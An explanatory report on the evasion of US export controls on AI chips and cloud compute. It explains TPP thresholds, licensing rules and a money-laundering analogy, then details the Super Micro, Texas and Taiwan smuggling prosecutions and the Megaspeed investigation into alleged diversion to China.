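# Detecting and preventing the evasion of AI chip and cloud-compute restrictions

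## What is restricted, and what it means to launder compute

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has since extended the requirement to more destinations and buyers. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited who may rent large amounts of capacity on such chips abroad. Companies that the rules shut out have still obtained capacity. Some bought smuggled servers, US authorities suspect others of buying through front companies, and many rented machines in a third country, which was lawful for most of this period.

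In this field, compute means processing capacity for training or running AI models, whether owned or rented. Compute laundering means using intermediaries to hide who really obtains or uses restricted chips or capacity. The term is descriptive and has no legal standing, so prosecutors in these cases instead allege offenses such as conspiracy to smuggle.

### Chips, servers and data centres

Most of the restricted chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw 3D scenes in video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training an AI model requires the same kind of work on a far larger scale.

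Computer makers mount several GPUs, commonly eight, in a server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the trade to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, in testimony reported by The Straits Times in *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' parts, and the finished machines go to data centres or cloud providers. Huang called this chain "very complicated" and blamed it for the smuggling he now conceded was happening. The company that designed the chip is often not the company that sold the machine, and the goods in a "chip smuggling" case are often whole servers.

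A GPU data centre is a building full of such servers, with enough power and cooling to run them and fast cabling that lets thousands of GPUs work on one model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, enough at the time for a large training run. It adds that only a minority of these held AI chips, and that nobody knew exactly how many.

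The owner of the building doesn't have to be the user. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider keeps the hardware and rents out access to it, usually by the hour, and the customer can log in over the internet from anywhere.

A government that wants to slow another country's AI work can restrict chips more easily than data or algorithms, which can be copied at almost no cost. Very few companies can design or make a competitive chip, and the United States has strong control over the supply chain they depend on. Chips are also easy to count, even when customers rent them instead of buying them. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so, as Egan and Heim point out, they already have the figure a regulator would want. A serious training run is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of GPUs and megawatts of power.

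That last point applies much more to the finished cluster than to its parts, since one server fits in a crate. Egan and Heim thought a few restricted chips in China were not a strategic concern in themselves, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a cluster that is.

Regulators also need a way to say which chips they mean without naming products, since a manufacturer can always rename a product. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

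TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length makes different number formats comparable. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is twice as large, so the result is nearly the same. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,656. Exporters have to calculate this total themselves, because applications for AI chip licences must state the total aggregated TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile publishes.

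TPP measures a chip's maximum arithmetic performance. It doesn't account for how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with neighbouring chips, both of which matter a good deal in practice. Researchers who estimate how much compute has leaked mostly use a looser unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

### What the rules require

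The first limits on Nvidia's high-end chips date from August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the general rule on 7 October. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods with both civil and military uses. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages over two weeks, which some companies thought was too fast. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have allowed buyers in China to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. According to the same document, the controls are meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons development, military AI and high-tech surveillance.

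Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* explains how to check these in order. The seller looks up the item's classification number and the reason BIS controls it, then checks a country chart to see whether that reason applies to the destination. Even if it doesn't, the sale can still need a licence because of who the buyer is or how the buyer plans to use the item.

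The clearest case is the Entity List, a published list of foreign parties. For most parties on it, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary consumer goods that appear on no control list.

An exporter can still sell a chip that requires a licence if BIS approves the application. The outcome usually depends on BIS's stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the application will almost certainly fail, and under a "presumption of approval" it will almost certainly succeed. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. US chipmakers have since won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 of their less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, The Korea Times reports from congressional records. The Nvidia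 chips in China would therefore include many lawful ones. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely.

The October 2023 revision matters more for evasion because it dealt with the obvious workaround of buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS extended the licence requirement to a much longer list of countries, with a presumption of approval for most applicants there. It withheld that presumption from restricted-country companies, meaning those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5, which includes China). Two firms in the same foreign country could therefore order the same server and face opposite licensing policies if one belonged to a group headquartered in Beijing.

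Before November 2026, the controls depended on where a chip went and, from 2023, on the buyer's nationality, but they did not restrict who used the chip remotely. The Straits Times describes them as limits on destination alone, which omits the nationality rule.

Under the BIS guidance, a US-origin item also stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners resell it, and many foreign-made items fall under the same rules if they derive from certain US technology. On paper, the fifth owner of a server in Kuala Lumpur has much the same duties as the first exporter in California. A reexport is the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, as *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines it, is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a server can be transferred without being moved. Diversion occurs when an item ends up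 with a user, place or use other than the one declared or authorised.

All this depends on what sellers know, and the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly. The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security applies includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", such as a seller deliberately not asking questions.

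The standard works through red flags, which are signs of possible diversion that a seller must resolve before going ahead. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* lists, among others, a customer with little business background, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS later added orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and it singles out advanced computing items as goods for which a seller would normally know who that is. BIS also warns sellers, "Do not self-blind", and a company can be liable for what one of its employees knew.

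However, BIS lets sellers rely on what a customer declares without checking it, unless there is a red flag or another rule expressly requires a check. A smuggler therefore mainly needs to place an order that contains nothing suspicious.

### The comparison with money laundering

Banks have faced a version of this problem for half a century. People who write about chip controls borrow freely from the banks' vocabulary, and much of it applies.

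In money laundering, placement is when criminal cash first enters the financial system, for example as the takings of a restaurant with few diners. The equivalent for compute is the first order, when a buyer with a clean record and a plausible business asks a server maker for machines. Layering is the series of transfers that follows, through enough accounts, companies and countries to make the trail tedious to trace. Servers can be layered in the same way when a distributor buys them, a forwarder stores them, and a company in another country takes delivery. Each step is a reexport or an in-country transfer with its own paperwork.

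Structuring means breaking a large transaction into pieces that each stay under a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers began splitting their deposits to avoid this until the law made splitting an offence. Egan and Heim expected developers to do the same with compute, either by dividing a big project into sub-projects below whatever threshold triggered a check or by appearing to one provider as several customers.

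The beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls a customer. Shell companies hide beneficial owners from banks, and they can hide a Chinese parent from a server maker, which then applies the wrong licensing policy in good faith. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim quote, a bank looks for a person with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership, whereas the 2023 chip rule depends on where a company has its headquarters.

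Of the tools used against money laundering, suspicious-activity reports transfer least well to chip sales. Banks must file them with the US Treasury, where a dedicated unit collects them and investigates. Under the BIS guidance, a chip seller who cannot explain a red flag can either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. Dropping the deal draws less attention, but the buyer can then try another seller who doesn't know about the red flag. Even among banks, the reports took a long time to work. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers.

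The comparison to money laundering also fails in more basic ways. The first is that a money launderer hides where money came from, while the intermediaries in chip sales hide where the chips are going. The chips themselves come from a legitimate factory. Terrorist financing is a closer comparison, because that money may also come from a legal source and the crime lies in where it goes.

Chips are also easier to trace than money. Dollars are interchangeable, so a particular dollar can't be traced once it has passed through enough accounts. But a chip carries a serial number, so an inspector who finds it in the wrong country two years later can in principle trace it back to the first buyer, regardless of the paperwork in between. Smugglers know this. In a Texas case, The Korea Times reports, the suspects allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on the shipments with those of a company that did not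 exist.

A customer uses up rented capacity as the provider supplies it, so, unlike with chips, there is nothing to seize afterwards. The customer may be left with a better model, which can be moved anywhere. Checks on renting therefore have to work before or during the rental, while checks on hardware can also work after the sale. However, a provider can cut off further access during a rental, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has shipped. Egan and Heim based their case for regulating cloud access, rather than banning it, largely on this difference.

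The last difference is legal. Money laundering presupposes a crime that produced the money, but before November 2026 a Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia under its own name had, in most cases, broken no US rule. The fund manager Stephen Wu told The Straits Times that the chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The word "laundering" fits cases where someone concealed the customer, but applying it to all such renting assumes an offence that usually didn't exist.

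### Four routes round the rules

The simplest route is to smuggle the hardware. Someone buys servers for a permitted destination, then ships them on to China with false papers or labels. This route also has the most court records. Besides the Texas case, US prosecutors in 2026 charged three people affiliated with a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars, according to The Korea Times.

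A buyer can also use a front, a company that looks independent and orders chips in its own name on the buyer's behalf. The chips may then go to China or stay where the front put them. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known suspect. US authorities are criminally investigating unproven allegations that it routed large quantities of chips to Chinese companies.

Renting compute abroad requires no shipment of chips to China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global estimate cited by The Korea Times. The estimate does not separate AI chips from ordinary computing, or lawful customers from those who conceal their identity. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports of China-linked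 users who reached cloud providers through intermediaries that hid the users' identities.

The remaining route is to split the use across providers, which is structuring in the strict sense. Members of Tang and Tran's working group calculated that if a developer can spread a sensitive job over about ten clusters, a threshold meant to catch the job has to be ten times lower. At that level it starts to catch university laboratories and start-ups as well. Egan and Heim were less worried in 2023. They argued that developers want their GPUs in one tightly connected cluster, and that the provider notices an order of this size because it runs to tens of millions of dollars and goes through a sales team. Both groups treat splitting as a weakness to expect, and there is much less evidence of it than of smuggling.

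Restricting one route can also shift demand to another. In February 2026, nine months before the limits on renting took effect, Tang and Tran warned that companies that lose cloud access while some chips are still obtainable may go back to buying hardware, and that some of this demand would go to the grey market and smugglers.

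## Smuggled servers: the Super Micro, Texas and Taiwan prosecutions

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described three smuggling schemes in enough detail to trace the servers from purchase order to China. Two men, a broker in the Super Micro case and a businessman from the Houston area, have pleaded guilty. But most of the detail comes from accusations against other people, and a court may reject some of it.

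### Super Micro and the dummy servers

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company confirmed its link to all three in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and pointed out that it was not a defendant.

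According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer had to approve these sales internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly drew up false records that showed Company-1 as the end user.

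Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, and the manufacturer often sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places Company-1 in Thailand and names Alibaba as the recipient. Alibaba has denied receiving the hardware, and the Justice Department named neither company when it announced the charges.

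Press accounts give the size of the case as either $2.5 billion or about $510 million. The larger figure is the value of all servers Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The smaller one covers only US-assembled servers that went to China during about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* treats the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, and an FBI official also spoke of "billions" when the charges came out. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* distinguishes the orders, worth about $2.5 billion, from the diverted servers, worth at least $510 million.

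The amount diverted may well be higher than $510 million. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers in place of machines that had already left. The 74 servers in the Taiwan case were worth about $40 million, or some $540,000 each, and at that price $510 million would buy fewer than 1,000. The comparison is rough because server prices vary a lot by model, but it suggests that the defendants had more than three weeks of shipments to hide.

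Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious of Company-1. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, planned with Company-1's executives how to control access during the audits, and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers.

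An auditor can also inspect the servers in person. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummies, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's servers, when the real ones were already in China.

In December the Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. According to the Justice Department, Sun and another broker prepared for it by unpacking some of the August dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, putting these on the dummies and their boxes, and packing the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with an invoice would have found nothing wrong.

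It is unclear whether this fooled the inspectors. Prosecutors describe it as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the indictment followed three months later. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and the other broker at work, and the Justice Department published images from the footage. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team. They did not explain in the announcement what first led investigators to Company-1.

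Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts in October 2026, according to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The counts were conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, the last of which was not among the March charges. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* also reports the plea, citing newly unsealed court documents. Tom's Hardware gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027.

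Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The judge moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it harder to deny that a conspiracy existed, but prosecutors still have to prove that Liaw was part of it.

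Super Micro says the defendants deceived it. Fortune (2026) reports that, after an internal inquiry, the company dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has subpoenaed documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1. According to Mint, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry disclosed in November that it was investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, and complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation. The company disputes this.

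### Texas: false paperwork and an invented brand

The buyer in the Texas case was already in the United States, so nobody had to deceive a manufacturer about a foreign customer. Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City near Houston, bought from a supplier in North Carolina through his company, Hao Global. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that he and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

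US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said at a news conference that Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The money came from China, in wire transfers totalling more than $50 million. The Wire China traces one of the payments through the court documents. A company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold eight GPUs inside a server, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards.

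*Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement by the BIS special agent Tyler Fox, describes a Houston company whose dealings match Hsu's. In March 2025 the company arranged for the supplier to release GPUs for collection, and they reached a logistics company's warehouse in New York the next day. The warehouse was acting for a Chinese logistics firm, whose orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents. Shipping records show that GPUs the Houston company bought went on to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

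The supplier's sale to Hsu was domestic, so it needed no export licence. The government's main chance to detect the smuggling was the export declaration, which US law requires for any shipment worth $2,500 or more. But the exporter or its agent fills in the declaration. Hsu's paperwork misdescribed both the goods and their recipients, and Ganjei said the chips would be shipped as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers".

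Fox found similar declarations elsewhere in the network. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company declared shipments of "adapter" parts bound for Canada, marked them as needing no licence and left the classification number blank. The address given for the exporter, a Colorado company, was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

The $160 million includes chips that never left the country. Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million and paid $53 million, according to court documents cited by the local news site Covering Katy. Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China, and Ganjei said that investigators had stopped about $100 million more. CyberScoop's description of the whole $160 million as sold to Chinese businesses is therefore misleading. The Justice Department also says it seized "over $50 million" in Nvidia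 equipment and cash in the wider operation, which is separate from the roughly $50 million that came from China and the chips of similar value that went there.

Prosecutors accuse people other than Hsu of the relabelling in this case, and the Justice Department does not describe it as part of his plea. They charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate export controls. Both allegedly worked with a Hong Kong logistics company that, according to Fox, also sent money to the Houston buyer.

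Fox's account of the relabelling begins on 10 May 2025, when a representative of the logistics company that ran the New York warehouse spoke to agents. Fourteen pallets were waiting at the company's newer warehouse in New Jersey, and 26 more were on their way. Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour there and watched two men stick labels with the name SANDKYAN over Nvidia's. Agents could not find the brand anywhere else. One of the men told the agent that the change was for "export purposes" and that they probably shouldn't discuss it further. By the next day the boxes were labelled as containing an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with new serial numbers and QR codes.

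BIS took the goods, and the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of these people offered the agent $1 million to return the goods, on condition that inspectors could check them first. Yuan allegedly found the inspectors, at least four of them from his own company, and agreed to keep them from mentioning China.

Six inspectors came on 27 May with a checklist in English and Mandarin that included 91 H200 baseboards, which would hold 728 GPUs. After the inspection, the $1 million went to a Houston bank account that the US government had set up for the purpose. When three trucks came to collect the goods the next morning, BIS agents arrived and openly detained all the goods, worth about $30.3 million. Someone wrote "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone" in the chat where the buyers had planned the pickup.

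The messages Fox quotes from the following days show how the group tried to invent an end user. To get the GPUs released, they needed a plausible American customer, and Yuan's company was one candidate. A planning document in the chat listed the difficulties. A second Colorado company, which had already claimed the goods, was a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, so someone might need to build it a website. Naming a Singapore company as the seller might lead BIS to its bank records. After choosing a story, the group would still have to write contracts, purchase orders and invoices to match. Another member explained how to complete the compliance forms, with "USA" as the end user and large-scale simulations as the purpose. Yuan warned that the dates would not fit and that the authorities would notice.

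The network was meanwhile handling another 85 GPUs, older A100s, at the offices of Yuan's company in Virginia, where an employee was secretly helping the investigators. A contact in the network told the employee to replace Nvidia's labels with false ones. Yuan allegedly objected that false labels would look suspicious. The employee removed the original labels and gave them to agents. A parcel containing hundreds of printed SANDKYAN labels then arrived from Hong Kong.

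Agents followed the 85 GPUs to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. There they found the GPUs relabelled as "contactor controllers" for a buyer in Germany, a company that one of the alleged conspirators had registered. After the agents' visit, the destination on the paperwork changed to Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment, worth about $663,000, before it was flown out.

Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. If convicted, Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10. Hsu also faced up to 10 years, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

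### Taiwan: insiders at the companies doing the checks

The Taiwanese case involves far fewer servers than the Super Micro indictment, but it shows most clearly how the sellers' own checks should have worked. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people. One worked for Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two for Super Micro's, according to the Taipei Times (2026). No court has ruled on the charges.

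Prosecutors say the servers, which contain Nvidia's B300 chips, were subject to strict sales rules, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and provide documents on the end user and end use, which both Nvidia and Super Micro would verify. The buyer could not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site and confirm what the servers were for.

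Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller, got onto the whitelist. In February 2025 two men at the company, both surnamed Chen, allegedly began looking for a way to resell servers at a profit, and by July they had a buyer and an export plan. They ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data centre belonging to the hosting company Chief Telecom.

Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 such servers, and prosecutors allege that the defendants knew this and hid it. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang, asked Nvidia to approve the order and claimed that the required verification was complete. Super Micro then agreed to the sale. Site inspections are meant to catch such a shortfall, but one of the people vouching for the inspection in this case was allegedly part of the scheme.

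The order of 130 servers consisted of three transactions. In the first, Flying Tiger received two servers, but its original buyer then could not pay. The chief executive of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors, allegedly found a Chinese buyer to take over. In the second, a trader found another Chinese buyer, and Flying Tiger obtained 64 servers by giving Super Micro's Taiwan branch a false statement. All 66 servers went to China in three batches, 50 of them through Indonesia. The third transaction was for another 64 servers. Eight went through Japan and Hong Kong to Chinese buyers, bringing the total delivered to 74, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan.

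The case became public in May 2026. Prosecutors had the coast guard search 12 homes and offices, where investigators seized 50 servers along with phones, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million in cash, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026). By August, prosecutors had raised their count of seized servers to 56.

The servers were worth about $40 million. Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds of one of the Chens, who ran Flying Tiger and is still at large, at more than $21.2 million. Eight of the nine people charged face counts of breach of trust and forgery. The remaining defendant, a friend of one of the Super Micro managers, allegedly issued four false invoices to hide where the money went. The friend, that manager and Albatron's chief executive face a separate charge of aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's securities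 law.

None of these charges is for violating export controls. The case rests largely on the claim that employees betrayed their companies and falsified documents. The Taipei Times reports that Keelung prosecutors said the defendants were "fully aware" of the "rigorous internal control procedures" at Nvidia and Super Micro. If the prosecutors are right, the companies' rules were strict enough on paper, and the defendants knew which answers would satisfy them.

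### What the three schemes share

All three schemes needed a false end user, and the work required to create one depended on who had to be convinced. Hsu was buying inside the United States and needed little more than a company name and money. Company-1 had to convince an increasingly suspicious manufacturer, so it needed leases, a warehouse and eventually thousands of dummy servers. In the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, the difficult question was whether the declared user had a data centre big enough for the order, and the defendants allegedly answered it with a false document or a false assurance.

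Labels served opposite purposes in the two American cases. The SANDKYAN labels disguised real GPUs as ordinary parts so that they could leave the country, while the stickers in the Super Micro case made worthless copies look like real servers to hide the fact that the originals had left. Checking outgoing shipments might catch the first trick, and checking the customer's site might catch the second, provided that the inspector examines the machine as well as its label. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege forged documents but have not described any relabelling.

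Each scheme also sent goods through at least one other country on the way to China. The Super Micro servers went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, some of the Texas chips through Singapore and Malaysia, and the Taiwanese servers through Indonesia or Japan. This lets the exporter declare a destination that attracts less attention. Fox writes that the network behind the New Jersey warehouse falsely described its goods as meant for US customers or for places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where they would need no licence.

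The cases differ most in how sales staff were involved. The Taiwanese rules gave them a direct role in inspecting large orders, and prosecutors allege that two Super Micro sales managers agreed to share the proceeds of the illegal sale. Super Micro's American compliance team was separate from sales, but a co-founder in charge of business development could allegedly get the team's holds lifted. Prosecutors have not accused anyone at Hsu's supplier. His case shows that a smuggler can operate without an insider when the sale looks domestic, but he then depends on warehouse and shipping workers who may talk to investigators.

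## Megaspeed: a cloud company as the buyer

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware openly, as an approved Nvidia partner. It had space in several data centres, whereas Hao Global and Flying Tiger had no data centre of their own, so someone had to invent a use for their servers. US authorities suspect that some of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China. They have announced no charges against the company, which denies wrongdoing.

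### From gaming company to Nvidia partner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). 7Road is a Chinese gaming company that has state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed's managing director from March 2023 was Huang Le, better known as Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

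Bloomberg found that Nvidia approved the new business as a cloud partner within four days of its creation (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, carried by The Straits Times). Partners get priority access to Nvidia's latest technology. GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners".

Swiftdata, a Singapore company, now owns all of Megaspeed. It was formed in October 2023, the same month BIS issued its rule on restricted-country companies. The timing does not prove motive, but the rule would have covered Megaspeed if its parent had been in Shenzhen. With Swiftdata as the parent, the rule applied only if someone in China controlled Swiftdata.

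It is also unclear who ran the company. The filings list the same two Singapore citizens as the officers of Swiftdata and Megaspeed. According to press reports, Alice Huang left as managing director in late 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A seller who relied on the filings would not have found her listed as an officer.

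### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* repeats Bloomberg's estimate that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

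Little if any of this hardware was in Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips "did not even enter Singapore" and went to other countries, The Korea Times reports. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. Megaspeed did much of its buying through a Malaysian subsidiary, which bought nearly $2 billion of advanced chips, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes Australia's *Megaspeed International*.

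Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The headline of HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts with Alibaba* attributes the whole sum to an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, but the article describes Apex as only one of the parties. The total includes customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as hardware, so it may count both a deposit and the machines it paid for.

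Two of the largest entries do involve Apex. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, more than six times the price of the servers in the Taiwan case, which suggests that each system is a full rack. If each is a 72-chip rack, a type that Megaspeed advertises, the 440 systems would hold about 32,000 chips.

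Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, not to sell hardware. The records don't identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China. Advance payments of this kind may also explain why Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show almost $3 billion of new assets but only $844,555 of cash spent on investing.

### The Shanghai data centre

The allegation that servers ended up with a company in Shanghai concerns a site called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which local media describe as big enough for 800,000 servers. Bloomberg's reporters found Chinese loan documents that list Nvidia hardware at the site. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Shanghai Kezhan had described a GB200 server, also a Blackwell system, and disclosed 32 servers with H200s. Shipping Blackwell chips to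 China has always required a US licence.

Both companies have ties to Megaspeed. Shuoyao confirmed that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". 7Road acquired a sixth of Kezhan in 2024, and the Chinese business publication Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns the rest. Also in 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project and presented it as its largest data centre, without saying which country it was in.

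These ties between the companies don't show how the servers got to the site. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there, and the one rack whose origin is known seems to have come from someone else. The rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial number to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026). Gigabyte didn't name the customer but said it was neither Megaspeed nor one of the affiliates that the US government had blacklisted.

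Trade records show an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Kezhan in Shanghai in May 2025. The customs document called the goods "storage chassis" but used the product code for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 each. Bloomberg considers that far too much for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Hopper-generation chips such as the H100 and H200. Bloomberg does not identify the sender.

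Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, sent chips abroad. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that exporting advanced US chips from Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025, and that the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. The May shipment came before that requirement, but giving customs false information is a serious offence even when no permit is needed.

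### Three investigations and a blacklisting

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the investigation, which is now criminal. This timeline comes from a joint statement that the two departments issued on 16 November 2026, summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

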